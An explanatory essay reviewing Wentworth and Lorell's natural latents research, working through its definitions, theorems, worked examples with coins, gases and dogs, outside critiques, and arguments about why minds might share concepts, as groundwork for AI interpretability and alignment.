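# "Natural Latents: The Concepts" (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) and the state of natural abstraction research

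## The research programme behind the post

A natural latent is a quantity that summarises all the information that the parts of a system share, and nothing else. In a gas at rest, the average energy is a natural latent. It includes everything you can learn about one chunk of the gas from another chunk some distance away, and leaves out the motions of individual molecules. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed the idea in 2023 as part of their research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. They published the mathematics that December in *Natural Latents: The Math*, which contains theorems and a few examples but very little commentary. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, published on 20 March 2024, supplied the commentary.

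*The Concepts* is a tutorial that Wentworth and Lorell wrote mainly for people who want to use natural latents to clarify their own thinking, and secondarily for researchers who might build on the theorems. They give two conditions for a natural latent (the parts are independent of each other once you know the latent, and you can work out the latent from any one part) and try them on gases, dogs, coins, magnets, a chair and the law. They don't call the post a progress report, though Wentworth does write such reports. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update*, from September 2021, assesses six months of his work.

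Still, a tutorial depends on what its authors can do when they write it. Wentworth and Lorell chose examples they thought they could handle, and they mostly said where their arguments were incomplete. For instance, they list as an open question why people organise their thinking around quantities too large for anyone to know in full, and they admit to "a lot of sketchiness" in their account of how words get their meanings. So the post gives a usable picture of where the research stood in early 2024, though how far along that was depends on the programme's goal.

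### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The research programme aimed to test, and if possible prove, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds studying the same world arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Intro* (April 2021) introduced the project and split the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, learn approximately the same summaries. Wentworth thought the first two claims should be tested by experiment, and hoped to prove theorems about convergence.

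One of Wentworth's illustrations is an early scientist who studies how fast a sled slides down a hill. Billions of things could affect the speed, from the weight of the sled to the phase of the moon, but the scientist gets a consistent speed by controlling perhaps a dozen of them. Wentworth thinks every science works this way. The example is good evidence for abstractability but weaker evidence for convergence, since a small sufficient summary could exist without every mind finding it, or storing it in a form that another mind could recognise.

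### Why alignment might depend on it

Wentworth explains his strategy in a series of posts called *The Plan*. In the first, from December 2021, he gave the strategy a better than even chance of working in time, and his median guess was that human-level AI was 10 to 15 years away. A year later, in *The Plan* (2022), he disclosed a more hopeful private estimate of about eight years in all, with three for the core theory and five for moving from theory to practice, and some overlap between them. On that schedule the theory was due around the end of 2024, nine months after *The Concepts*.

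*The Plan* (2023) is the fullest statement of the programme. Wentworth wants to understand agency and abstraction well enough to make interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, work reliably. Researchers would then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good goal and redirect the AI's own problem-solving machinery towards it. He is open to other routes, but he thinks nearly all of them require a better understanding of abstraction. That is why he works on it and calls it a "robust bottleneck". He and Lorell still held this view at the end of 2025, in *The Plan* (2025).

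Interpretability researchers often find a neuron that responds to trees, for example, and also to several unrelated things. This can make networks look hopelessly messy. Wentworth thinks the problem is that the researchers decided in advance to treat neurons as the units of meaning, with no reason to think that the network's concepts would line up with them. He thinks treating directions in the network's activity as the units is the same mistake.

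Researchers have to find the right units and also work out what those units represent. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a follow-up from May 2024, Wentworth and Lorell imagine Alice, who thinks of a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, and Bob, who predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Both assign the same probabilities to the next number, but this doesn't settle whether anything inside Bob's network corresponds to the bias of Alice's die. Researchers need to answer that question for interpretability to be useful for alignment.

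Human values raise the same difficulty. People cared about friends and trees long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so the things they value are variables in their own models of the world. Yet somebody who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. To act on this wish, an AI needs a concept that matches the planter's concept of the tree, and its goals have to be defined in terms of that concept. Wentworth calls this difficulty the pointers problem.

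Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, that would not be enough to make AI safe. Wentworth gives roughly a 10% chance to "alignment by default", in which networks learn human-like concepts and ordinary reward training is enough to align them. He expects networks to learn the concepts, but the reward is a problem because human raters make predictable errors, and a network that learns to predict their ratings also learns those errors.

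### Latents, independence and bits

One small example introduces the few probability terms used in the mathematics. A bag holds two coins. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it twice without revealing which one it is.

Before any flip, the chance of heads on the second flip is 50%. If the first flip lands heads, that chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, because the coin is now probably A, so the flips are dependent. But if you know the coin is A, the chance of heads on the second flip is 90% however the first one landed. The flips are *conditionally independent* given the coin. The identity of the coin is a *latent variable*, or latent, which you never observe directly but use to explain what you do observe.

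Bits measure how strong the dependence is. The uncertainty in a variable, its entropy, is the sum of −p log₂ p over its possible values, where p is the probability of each value. A 50/50 flip has 1 bit of entropy and an 82/18 flip has 0.68, so seeing the first flip removes 0.32 bits of uncertainty about the second. This reduction is the *mutual information* between the flips. Given the coin, their mutual information is zero. If you see only a label on the coin that is right 95% of the time, the flips still have about 0.04 bits of mutual information given the label, so they are approximately independent, and those 0.04 bits are the approximation error.

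Wentworth and Lorell use "latent" broadly. In *The Math*, a latent over some observations is any rule that gives the probability of each of its values for each way the observations might come out. After two heads, for example, the rule for the coin puts about 99% on A. Different minds can apply different rules to the same observations, so a theory of natural abstraction has to pick out the few latents that quite different minds would have reason to share.

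### Information far away

Wentworth earlier identified natural abstractions as the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away, in space or in time. For example, a resistor in a circuit contains an enormous number of moving molecules, but noise wipes out the information about their individual motions before it reaches the rest of the circuit. Only the relation between voltage and current remains relevant there.

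His main result here was *The Telephone Theorem* (August 2021), named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. The original message is M₀ and the later versions are M₁, M₂ and so on, where each version depends only on the one before it.

1. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ can never rise as n grows, because no player can add information about a message that only earlier players heard.
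2. It can never fall below zero either, so it must level off.
3. Once it has nearly levelled off, each player passes on almost everything that is left. Whatever the players keep losing a little of, they eventually lose altogether.
4. Information passes on perfectly only if some feature of Mₙ equals some feature of Mₙ₊₁ with probability 1, and that feature holds everything that Mₙ reveals about M₀.

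In the party game, the length of the message might be such a feature. In a sealed box of gas, the messages correspond to the states of all the molecules at successive moments. Energy, volume and the number of molecules stay fixed while chaos scrambles everything else, so a forecast of the distant future can use those three quantities and little more. Physicists also use them to describe a gas, which is the sort of match the hypothesis predicts.

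The equality in step 4 may hold only in the limit. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an original, each with a small random error, and throws the original away, then repeats the process with each new piece. No piece exactly matches its parent, but the average length of a generation converges because the errors cancel better as the number of pieces grows. If one cut has error variance σ², the average picks up σ²/2 in the first generation, σ²/4 in the next, and σ² in total, so in the limit it is as informative as a single measurement of the original string with error variance σ².

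One reader complained in the comments that the theorem is nearly a tautology, since the conserved "feature" can simply be the probability distribution over M₀ given Mₙ. This describes the proof fairly. We know to use temperature and pressure because we know physics, and the theorem doesn't show how to find their counterparts in an unfamiliar system.

The theorem's larger defect is that it holds only in the limit. It guarantees nothing at any finite distance, and it does not bound the error when a quantity is only roughly conserved, as is the case for nearly every concept people use. It was still Wentworth's main foundation for the mathematics of abstraction for about a year and a half, as he recalled in *The Lightcone Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023). When he and Lorell introduced natural latents, they said the major missing piece had been a way to handle approximation.

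### The reviews of March 2023

Outside readers had reached much the same verdict by then. In March 2023, three AI safety researchers, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, wrote out full proofs of some of the results and criticised the programme at length. They used a turning gear to illustrate a problem with limits. The gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but noise makes it undetectable from another galaxy. A theory of what survives at infinite distance would therefore discard the rotation along with the details of the gear's atoms.

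They also objected that the definitions depend on how one divides up the world. If two particles always sit on the same side of a midpoint, knowing one's position gives information about the other's. But if the same pair is described by its centre of mass and the gap between the particles, the shared information can vanish. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replied that physical influence is local and so favours some divisions over others. This did not fully persuade the reviewers.

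The reviewers' most serious objection is probably the one about encoding. A message scrambled by a function that nobody can reverse in practice still contains, by the measure of information theory, everything in the original. Two minds could therefore hold "the same" concept in this sense and have no workable way to translate between them, even though translation was the reason for wanting the hypothesis. Wentworth agreed that the results left this out. The reviewers also worried that nobody had run a major experiment almost two years after the project was announced.

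Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, published a review the same month. He shared the hope behind the work. He noted that anyone who isn't omniscient, even a superintelligence, has to rely on a gas's energy to predict its state in the far future. He asked how to get from energy to concepts like "window". The theorem he examined, a later relative of the Telephone Theorem, held only for infinitely many variables, so it didn't cover the finite number of windows in the world.

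Soares's second objection was to a theorem that Wentworth hoped would show that abstractions take a simple mathematical form. Wentworth assumes in the proof that a small summary of the data exists, but Soares thought the whole question was why such summaries exist so often. Wentworth conceded that the theorem didn't explain this. More broadly, Soares argued that Wentworth claimed more in his prose than his theorems supported.

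Natural latents partly address this. In the 2023 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth listed three advantages over the older mathematics: natural latents don't require infinite systems, they allow approximation, and they work with any probabilistic model, whereas the Telephone Theorem required a map of what influences what. The encoding problem remains because the new definition, like the older mathematics, concerns only how much information variables share.

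### What would count as progress

The programme's aims and its critics' complaints together suggest five tests for a progress report.

1. It should contain a usable definition, one that somebody other than Wentworth or Lorell could apply to a candidate concept and get a yes or a no.
2. The guarantees should survive approximation. If the conditions fail by a few hundredths of a bit in a finite system, the conclusions should fail by a similarly small and known amount.
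3. There should be a reason for minds to use such variables. A definition could pick out elegant quantities that no brain or network ever bothers to represent, and the hypothesis would then be false however good the theorems were.
4. Researchers should have a way to find the variables in data without knowing the answer beforehand. In 2021 Wentworth called the instrument he wanted an "abstraction thermometer", and in 2023 a "pragmascope".
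5. Something practical should work. At the end of 2023 Wentworth and Lorell had spent a couple of months trying to get the theory to fit human concepts inside Stable Diffusion, a network that generates images, and they planned to turn any success into a simple product and see whether people would buy it.

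## How to check whether something is a natural latent

To check for a natural latent, you choose the parts of a system, propose a candidate quantity that might summarize what they share, and test it for mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell introduce the check in *The Concepts* with an art project. Alice draws random purple and green lines on a sheet of paper. She sends Bob a copy with only the green lines, and he adds random purple lines of his own. The parts are the two finished pictures, and the candidate is the set of green lines.

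The candidate satisfies mediation. Once you know the green lines, you can't learn anything more about Bob's picture from the rest of Alice's, because Bob never saw her purple lines. The candidate also satisfies redundancy, because you can read all the green lines off either picture. Mediation ensures that the candidate includes everything the pictures share, and redundancy ensures that it doesn't include anything else.

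Other candidates fail. Alice's whole picture passes mediation but not redundancy, because you can't recover her purple lines from Bob's picture. The green lines on the left half of the sheet pass redundancy but not mediation, because the pictures also share the green lines on the right.

### The conditions in symbols

For two parts X₁ and X₂ and a latent L, the conditions are:

- **Mediation:** I(X₁; X₂ | L) = 0
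- **Redundancy:** I(L; X₂ | X₁) = 0 and I(L; X₁ | X₂) = 0

Here I(A; B | C) is the average mutual information that remains between A and B once you know C. The redundancy line means that once you have seen one part, you learn nothing more about the latent from the other. This form allows the latent to have some random noise of its own, while a stricter form requires each part alone to determine the latent's value. In *The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell called redundancy "insensitivity", and they sometimes call mediation "independence".

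Exact natural latents are rare, for a reason that Wentworth explained to a reader of *The Math*:

1. Redundancy means that X₁ alone, X₂ alone and both together all give the same probabilities for L.
2. So if a value of X₁ and a value of X₂ can ever occur together, they must give the same probabilities for L.
3. If every value of X₁ can occur with every value of X₂, then all values of both parts give the same probabilities, and L has nothing to do with either part.
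4. Knowing such an L can't make the parts independent unless they were independent already.

Dependent parts therefore have an exact natural latent only if some combinations of their values are impossible. For instance, Alice's and Bob's pictures never have different green lines. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (September 2025) describes the exact case as a constraint: some feature of one part always equals some feature of the other, and the parts are independent once you know that feature's value. This suggests looking for candidates by asking what the parts must have in common.

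### Flips of a biased coin

Suppose the parts are three flips of a coin with unknown bias. The bias is the obvious candidate for a natural latent. It passes mediation, because the flips are independent once you know the bias, but it fails redundancy, because even two flips aren't enough to determine the bias.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that every other candidate fails too. Redundancy requires that you can recover the candidate from the first flip alone. That flip has only two outcomes, so the candidate can hold at most one bit, and they conclude that it must be equivalent to the first flip. But you can't recover the first flip from the other two, and those two are still dependent once you know the first. They don't consider a constant, which passes redundancy trivially but fails mediation because it leaves the flips as dependent as before.

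With 1,000 flips, you can take the first 500 as one set and the last 500 as the other. The sets are still independent given the bias, and now either one gives a good estimate of it. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the bias is a natural latent over the two sets.

A natural latent here can only be approximate, because any 500 outcomes in one part can occur with any 500 in the other. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start and the latent is the exact bias, the mediation error is zero, and the redundancy error is how much more the second part tells you about the bias after you have seen the first.

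With single flips, the uncertainty about the second flip is 1 bit before the first is seen. After one head, the chance of another is 2/3, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty, so the flips share 0.08 bits. If you knew the bias, the uncertainty would average 0.72 bits. The second flip therefore adds 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20 bits of information about the bias beyond what the first gives, more than twice what the flips share.

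For large sets, the error of an estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flips. A second set of the same size makes the estimate more precise by a factor of √2, which adds log₂ √2 = 0.5 bits. Two sets of n flips share roughly ½ log₂ n − 1.1 bits of information.

| Parts | Shared information | Redundancy error | Error relative to shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
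| Two single flips | 0.08 bits | 0.20 bits | 240% |
| Two sets of 500 | 3.4 bits | 0.50 bits | 15% |
| Two sets of 1,000,000 | 8.9 bits | 0.50 bits | 6% |

The absolute error is larger for the sets of 500 flips than for single flips, and it stays at half a bit however many flips you add. It shrinks only relative to the information the parts share. This is why Wentworth and Lorell write that you can estimate the bias "to reasonable precision". A set of 500 flips determines the bias to within about 0.02, and the remaining half bit concerns its finer digits.

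A fixed threshold in bits would also be a poor test. For two single flips, a constant has a total error of 0.08 bits, far below the 0.50 for the sets of 500, yet it carries no information about the flips. When a reader asked how three flips differ fundamentally from a thousand, Wentworth agreed that the only difference is how good the approximation is. So the check gives a clear yes or no only after you decide how much error to tolerate relative to the amount of information involved.

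You can reduce the redundancy error by choosing a coarser latent, but then the mediation error grows. In an example from *Natural Latents*, Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether most flips were heads. A second batch of 1,000 flips predicts this median with an error of only 0.058 bits. But the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only about 0.9 of them, which leaves a mediation error of about 2.9 bits.

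### Why the observed frequency fails

The observed frequency of heads is not a valid substitute for a coin's true bias, even though the bias can't be observed directly. Wentworth and Lorell make this point in *The Math* with rolls of a die. If you know that exactly 520 of 1,000 flips were heads and you count 519 heads in the first 999, the last flip must have been heads. Given the frequency, then, the flips are dependent, so mediation fails. Redundancy also fails, because 999 flips don't tell you the exact total.

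Grouping the flips doesn't help. Two sets of 500 flips share 3.4 bits of information, and about 4.6 bits once you know the total number of heads, because you can then work out the number of heads in one set from the number in the other.

A noisy estimate of the bias works better. To make one, you pick a bias at random, weighting each possible value by its probability given the flips. This pick has the same statistical relation to the flips as the true bias, so it has exactly the same errors, zero for mediation and half a bit for redundancy. After 1,000 flips of a fairly even coin, the random pick typically moves the estimate by about 0.015, while a single flip changes the frequency by only 0.001. The noise therefore hides the exact count, which caused the trouble. Wentworth and Lorell say the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve this point.

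### Dogs, and two kinds of redundancy

The same candidate can pass or fail depending on the parts. Suppose the candidate is the general properties of dogs, such as how many legs they usually have. If the parts are single dogs, it fails redundancy, because the dog you happen to look at may have three legs. Wentworth and Lorell instead use large random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs, without sorting them by breed. Each set then gives a decent estimate of the general properties. Closely related dogs are alike in ways that these properties don't explain, but most dogs aren't closely related, so you can choose sets that largely avoid the problem. (You also need some way to pick out dogs in the first place, a circularity that Wentworth and Lorell treat separately.)

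Even over a large set, an average can fail the redundancy test. One commenter pointed out that averages are unreliable for quantities such as wealth, where a few extreme cases dominate. If one of two random samples of a thousand people includes a billionaire, their average wealth can be very different, and the average then fails redundancy. A number that describes how quickly fortunes become rarer as they get larger might still pass.

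Subgroups cause a different problem. Children, for example, share more with each other than with people in general. A reader of *The Math* objected that a latent for "human" would have to include the statistics of every such group to pass mediation, which would make it much bigger and uglier than the everyday concept. Another reader suggested building concepts in levels. Individual trees don't share a natural latent, because two firs share features that an acacia lacks. But if you take "fir", "acacia" and "elm" as the parts, "tree" could be the latent over them. This seems closer to how people use such words, though you have to find the kinds of tree first.

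Wentworth and Lorell admit that using random sets is a little clumsy. The sets are needed because strong redundancy requires that you can work out the latent from any one part. *The Math* uses weak redundancy, which requires only that you can still work out the latent after leaving out any one part. Single dogs can then serve as the parts, because leaving out one dog hardly changes the statistics. Single coin flips also work, because leaving out one flip in a thousand loses only about 0.0007 bits of information about the bias.

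The drawback is that the guarantees are weaker, because the error bound that Wentworth and Lorell can prove grows with the number of parts. In *Natural Latents*, they therefore advise treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two parts of 500.

### Gases, magnets and phase changes

For an isolated gas near equilibrium, the energy is a natural latent over the states of the gas at well-separated times. It is also a natural latent over distant chunks of the gas at a single time, since you can estimate it precisely from any chunk. It isn't a natural latent over neighbouring chunks, because their molecules affect each other in ways that the energy doesn't capture. Wentworth and Lorell say that many different choices of distant chunks usually give approximately the same latent. If so, the choice of parts matters less than the dog example suggests.

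If the gas is in a piston that can expand, take in heat or leak, energy is no longer enough. From one chunk, you can now work out the temperature, pressure and density of the others, and all three together are the natural latent. By the ideal gas law, pressure is proportional to density times temperature, so any two determine the third. Wentworth and Lorell count any pair as the same latent as all three, because the pair holds the same information.

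If this piston pushes against a second one of the same radius, whose gas has a different temperature and density, the pressures become equal, so pressure alone is the natural latent between the two pistons. Pressure alone isn't enough to be the natural latent between two chunks of gas within either piston, because they also share a temperature. If the pistons exchange heat instead of pushing against each other, temperature is the natural latent between them.

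In all these examples, mediation depends on what the observer can work out. A reader of *The Math* imagined a room that was once warm on one side and cold on the other. Because the laws of motion are deterministic, a computer with unlimited power could find traces of that history in the molecules. For that computer, distant chunks would not be independent even given temperature and pressure. They are independent only for observers who can't follow the molecules, such as humans. The check in the post is explicitly relative to the user's own intuitive model of the system.

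In the Ising model, a standard simplified model of a magnet, the natural latent depends on how strongly neighbours align and on what you take as the parts. The model is a large grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. When this tendency is weak, distant regions are nearly independent, so the natural latent is empty. When it is strong enough, most of the magnets settle on one direction. That direction is the natural latent, because distant regions are independent given it and any large enough region reveals it. If you take single magnets as the parts instead, you find no natural latent, because each magnet also depends on its neighbours.

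Wentworth and Lorell define a phase change as a change in which variables are natural latents. When a magnet flips from mostly up to mostly down, only the value of its latent changes, so the flip is not a phase change. If you cool the gas in the piston until it becomes solid, temperature and pressure stop being the natural latent over its chunks, because the solid's shape persists over time and each piece reveals the position and orientation of the whole.

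### Information held only in combinations

A reader raised the most serious difficulty in the comments on the post, pointing out that you can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, since an atom in the same state could just as well be part of a cat or an elephant. "This is a dog" is information about how the atoms are combined. The simplest example of such information is the XOR of two random bits, a third bit that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Either of the first two bits alone gives no information about the third, but together they determine it.

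Wentworth replied that he and Lorell were working on this problem. He wanted a condition between strong and weak redundancy. Strong redundancy is too strict, because no single atom is enough to identify a dog, and weak redundancy is too loose, because you can still recognise the dog after removing far more than one atom. Perhaps, if you can recognise the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms, the atoms have some simple probability structure given "dog", with an error that shrinks as that percentage does.

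Wentworth himself said that this fails as first stated. XOR-based tricks can spread a message over many pieces so that any 2% of them reveal it while any smaller number reveal nothing. He thought each piece would need to hold an enormous amount of information for this to work, so limiting the size of the pieces might fix the problem.

That hope looks too optimistic, because Shamir's scheme, a well-known method of splitting a secret, does the same thing with small pieces. It can split one into 1,000 pieces of about 10 bits each, so that any 20 reveal the secret and any 19 reveal nothing about it. The pieces are far from independent given the secret, because the secret and any 19 pieces determine all the others. A rule based only on what a random 2% reveals would therefore need a further restriction.

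The same reader developed the objection in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (September 2025), and argued that random samples are the wrong tool anyway, because the number of atoms you need depends on which ones you get. A small connected piece that contains a strand of DNA can identify a dog, but you would need far more atoms if they were scattered around the body.

The essay solves this by changing the parts again, this time to features such as the DNA, the shape of the skull and the bark, each of which consists of many atoms in a particular arrangement. You can tell from any one of these features that the animal is a dog, and they are roughly independent once you know that it is. Wentworth and Lorell use similar parts in the post when they ask how people tell that something is a dog. Even with these parts, the check requires background knowledge, since a dog's head might belong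 to a statue.

This works if someone supplies the features. To find them automatically, the essay's procedure has to examine every subset of the atoms, which is infeasible for anything larger than a toy system. The essay also leaves open how to define information held in combinations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell assume that two minds can agree on some way of dividing what they observe into parts.

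### Chairs, laws and other untested concepts

Wentworth and Lorell apply the check to a wooden chair and find two natural latents. The chair's position and orientation are natural over its pieces at a given moment, because you can work them out from any piece if you know the chair's shape. The shape is natural over time, because you can observe it at any moment. Both results leave out sound and heat passing through the wood, which also make the pieces dependent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating these as already known when you run the check.

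The general concept of a chair is harder to check. In *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a researcher who was learning the theory complained that it had too few examples and that their links to the mathematics were too hand-wavy. They proposed a standard list that includes balls in general and one particular ball, dogs in general and one particular dog, oranges, an ideal gas, monogamy and consciousness. A commenter wanted to add chairs but doubted they would pass. Stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats look very different, and may have in common only that one person can sit on them. Someone who examined only their shapes and materials could miss that, so the parts would probably have to include how people use them.

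The post's example of an abstract concept, and the one furthest from physics, is the law. Many people, police officers and courts agree on what the laws are, so you can learn the laws from any large enough group of these people, which satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell check only redundancy here and leave mediation aside, because people have much in common besides laws, and you would have to account for all of it before you could expect them to be independent.

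## What a natural latent guarantees, and why minds might use one

A variable that passes the check is both the smallest summary that makes the parts independent and the largest summary you can read off any single part. Wentworth and Lorell derive both facts from one theorem, which also specifies when one mind's model must contain another mind's concept. The arguments that minds actually use such variables are much weaker.

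### The central theorem

The theorem concerns two latents over two parts, X₁ and X₂. The first latent, L, satisfies mediation, and the second, L′, satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell call any variable that satisfies redundancy a *redund*. According to the theorem, L contains everything that L′ reveals about the parts. In symbols, I(L′; X₁, X₂ | L) = 0.

Wentworth and Lorell picture L as a pipe between the parts. Mediation means information can pass between them only through the pipe. You can learn L′ from either part, so it must have gone through the pipe, which means you can also learn it from L.

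The proof is short if each part alone fixes the value of L′:

1. Once you know L, the parts are independent, so anything you compute from X₁ is independent of anything you compute from X₂.
2. You can compute L′ from X₁, and you can also compute it from X₂. The two results always agree.
3. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies. So once you know L, only one value of L′ is possible.

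A looser version lets L′ include some random noise. It needs the extra condition that L and L′ are independent given the parts, or I(L; L′ | X₁, X₂) = 0. To see why, suppose the parts are two unrelated coin flips, L is a third flip, and L′ records whether the third flip matches the first. L satisfies mediation because the parts are independent anyway. L′ satisfies redundancy because knowing the parts doesn't help you predict it. Yet if you know L, you can work out the first flip from L′, so the conclusion fails. The extra condition rules this case out. It holds automatically if each part determines L′, and also if L and L′ belong to two minds that have no link except the data.

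The theorem still works when the conditions hold only approximately. In the strict version, knowing L leaves uncertainty about L′ of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. *Natural Latents* applies this to Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips, with the coin's bias as L and the median of the first batch as L′. The mediation error is zero and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. A more careful proof halves this limit, because Carol can compute the median exactly from the first batch and only the second batch contributes an error. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

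### The smallest and the largest summary

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so the theorem applies to it as either L′ or L. Taking it as L′ shows that you can recover it from any variable that makes the parts independent, so it is the smallest such variable. Taking it as L shows that you can recover every redund from it, so it is the largest redund.

In the art project, Alice's whole picture makes the two pictures independent, and it contains the green lines and her irrelevant purple ones. The green lines on the left half of the sheet are a redund, and the full set of green lines contains them. Likewise, in the gas, whether the temperature is above 50°C is a redund over two distant chunks, and you can tell whether it is from the pressure and temperature. The full history of every molecule between the chunks makes them independent, and you could calculate the pressure and temperature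 from it.

Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they hold the same information about the parts. All of this assumes that a natural latent exists. When none does, the largest redund is harder to characterize.

### Translation between two minds

These results turn the programme's aim into a claim mathematicians can prove. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Wentworth and Lorell apply them to an example involving Alice's biased die and Bob's neural network. The parts are the first 100 numbers and the next 100, and Alice's natural latent is the die's bias.

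- If some activity in Bob's network makes the two sets of numbers independent, it encodes the bias, and possibly other things too.
- If you can estimate some activity precisely from either set, then the bias encodes that activity. The activity might hold less than the bias does, such as only how often the die lands on 1 or 2.
- If the same activity does both, it is equivalent to the bias.

*Natural Latents* adds a converse. If Alice wants a guarantee that she can compute her latent from Bob's, whatever model he has, as long as his latent makes the parts independent, then her latent must be natural. This is because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Alice would then have to compute her latent from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so she would have to be able to compute it from X₂ alone as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy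 condition.

However, a mind that simply memorises the first 100 numbers is not very plausible. If Alice knew that Bob's concepts were more sensible than that, other kinds of latent might also be safe to translate. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by claiming the converse only "absent further constraints".

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the parts, they must divide the world into the same parts, and Bob's model must have a latent that makes those parts independent.

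Agreement on predictions is the most troublesome. When a reader pointed out that AIs can learn from data that humans can't use, Wentworth replied that the two agents may learn from different sources and need to agree only about the parts of the world in question. But nobody expects a human and an AI to agree exactly even there, and approximate agreement may not be enough. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a short post from October 2024, concedes that arguably small differences in predictions can sometimes make the theorems fail badly. It adds that the agents could in principle settle their differences by experiment. That would help little if the differences concern events too rare to test, or if the AI is the better predictor and its human overseers can't follow it.

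The assumption about Bob's latent is easy to satisfy in a way that makes the guarantee uninformative. A complete record of the network's activity while it reads the first 100 numbers probably makes the two sets independent, because it includes those numbers. The theorem then implies that you can compute the bias from the record, but you could already compute it from the numbers. An interpretability researcher learns something only by finding a much smaller part of the network whose activity also makes the two sets independent.

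Even then, the reviewers' encoding problem remains. A commenter on *The Concepts* described a related danger for alignment. "Good" might be a natural abstraction, but so might "seems good but is actually bad", and a network could store a mixture of the two that somebody would still have to separate.

Wentworth and Lorell tested the theory on real data in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, a follow-up from mid-2024. Lorell ran a standard clustering program twice on measurements of about 150 iris flowers, with different starting conditions, and treated the two runs as Alice and Bob. The cluster labels had about 1.57 bits of entropy. Knowing one run's label for a flower left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's. The theorem's limits on this uncertainty were 0.37 bits in one direction and 0.44 in the other, although they ignore the differences between the runs' predictions.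 The test was easy, since Alice and Bob shared an algorithm, a dataset and the same four measurements of each flower.

### The argument from limited memory

All these results assume that Alice already has a natural latent, so *The Concepts* gives two further arguments that real minds would have one.

The first concerns memory. Carol watches Alice draw her picture and will later have to make predictions about Bob's, but she doesn't know which predictions. She therefore wants to remember everything that might be relevant and, because her memory is finite, nothing else. The green lines are the smallest summary that does this. For a rigorous version, Wentworth and Lorell point to something like Wentworth's earlier Gooder Regulator Theorem.

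This works only if Carol's memory is the right size. With unlimited memory, she has no reason to forget the purple lines. If she can't remember even all the green lines, she has to choose among them, and the theorem doesn't determine which she should keep. One reader argued similarly that some green lines matter more than others, and that Carol would weigh the effort of remembering each one against how much it improved her predictions. Two people who weighed these things differently would remember different lines.

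Wentworth and Lorell themselves give dogs as a case the argument can't explain. The general properties of dogs include the typical dog genome, which they estimate takes up about 1.2 gigabytes. Nobody remembers all that, and people had the concept of a dog long before anyone could sequence DNA. So limited memory can't be why people have the concept.

People rely on properties they haven't seen, so remembering the visible ones would not be enough. A vet student who finds the spleen in one dog expects to find it in the same place in the next, because she already thinks of dogs as sharing an anatomy that she doesn't fully know. Wentworth and Lorell describe this as structuring one's model around a latent without knowing its value. They say it is an open research question why people do this.

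Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper repeats that systems with limited bandwidth should often represent natural latents, and adds that systems whose reasoning has to be robust to any single input should often track them too. The paper's other main claims are theorems, but it doesn't prove these two, which Wentworth and Lorell "intuitively expect".

### The argument from word learning

The second argument starts from how quickly people learn words, usually from between one and five labelled examples. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 8 million possible images, and 2 to the power of *that* number ways to sort them into dogs and non-dogs. Each labelled image can rule out about half of the remaining ways, so a learner who considered them all would need roughly 2 to the power of 8 million labelled images.

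Most of the learning must therefore happen before anyone says "dog". The learner finds patterns without using labels, and then has to match the word to one of a few candidates. If the candidates are clusters that barely overlap, a single example can be enough to show which cluster the word refers to.

Wentworth and Lorell then add that people agree on what "dog" means even though they have seen different dogs. So the candidate meanings must be patterns that you can work out from any typical sample, which is roughly the redundancy condition. If words also refer to the most informative such patterns, they refer to the largest redunds, which are natural latents wherever natural latents exist.

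The claim about a small stock of candidates is hard to dispute. Part of the reason, according to a commenter, is that by the time children learn "dog", they already have concepts such as animal, head and leg, and only need to notice a few differences from other mammals. The commenter guessed that the remaining choice takes closer to 8 bits of information than a million. That helps to explain why children learn the word quickly, but not how they learned the earlier concepts.

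The rest of the argument is weaker. Wentworth and Lorell assume, rather than derive, that words refer to the *most informative* redunds. One possible reason is that two people who each used a less informative redund could easily choose different ones. It's also unclear whether the number of natural latents is small. Grey dogs with three legs share properties of their own, as do countless other groups that nobody has a word for.

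Agreement among humans is also poor evidence about minds in general. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds converge on the same abstractions almost entirely because the minds are similar, not because the world favours those abstractions. People have similar brains, senses and needs, so the speed of word learning fits this view as well as it fits Wentworth's. Telling the two views apart requires comparing minds that differ. *Natural Latents* cites evidence that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations, some of which humans can interpret. This is some evidence for Wentworth's view, although many of those networks learned from text and photographs that humans produced.

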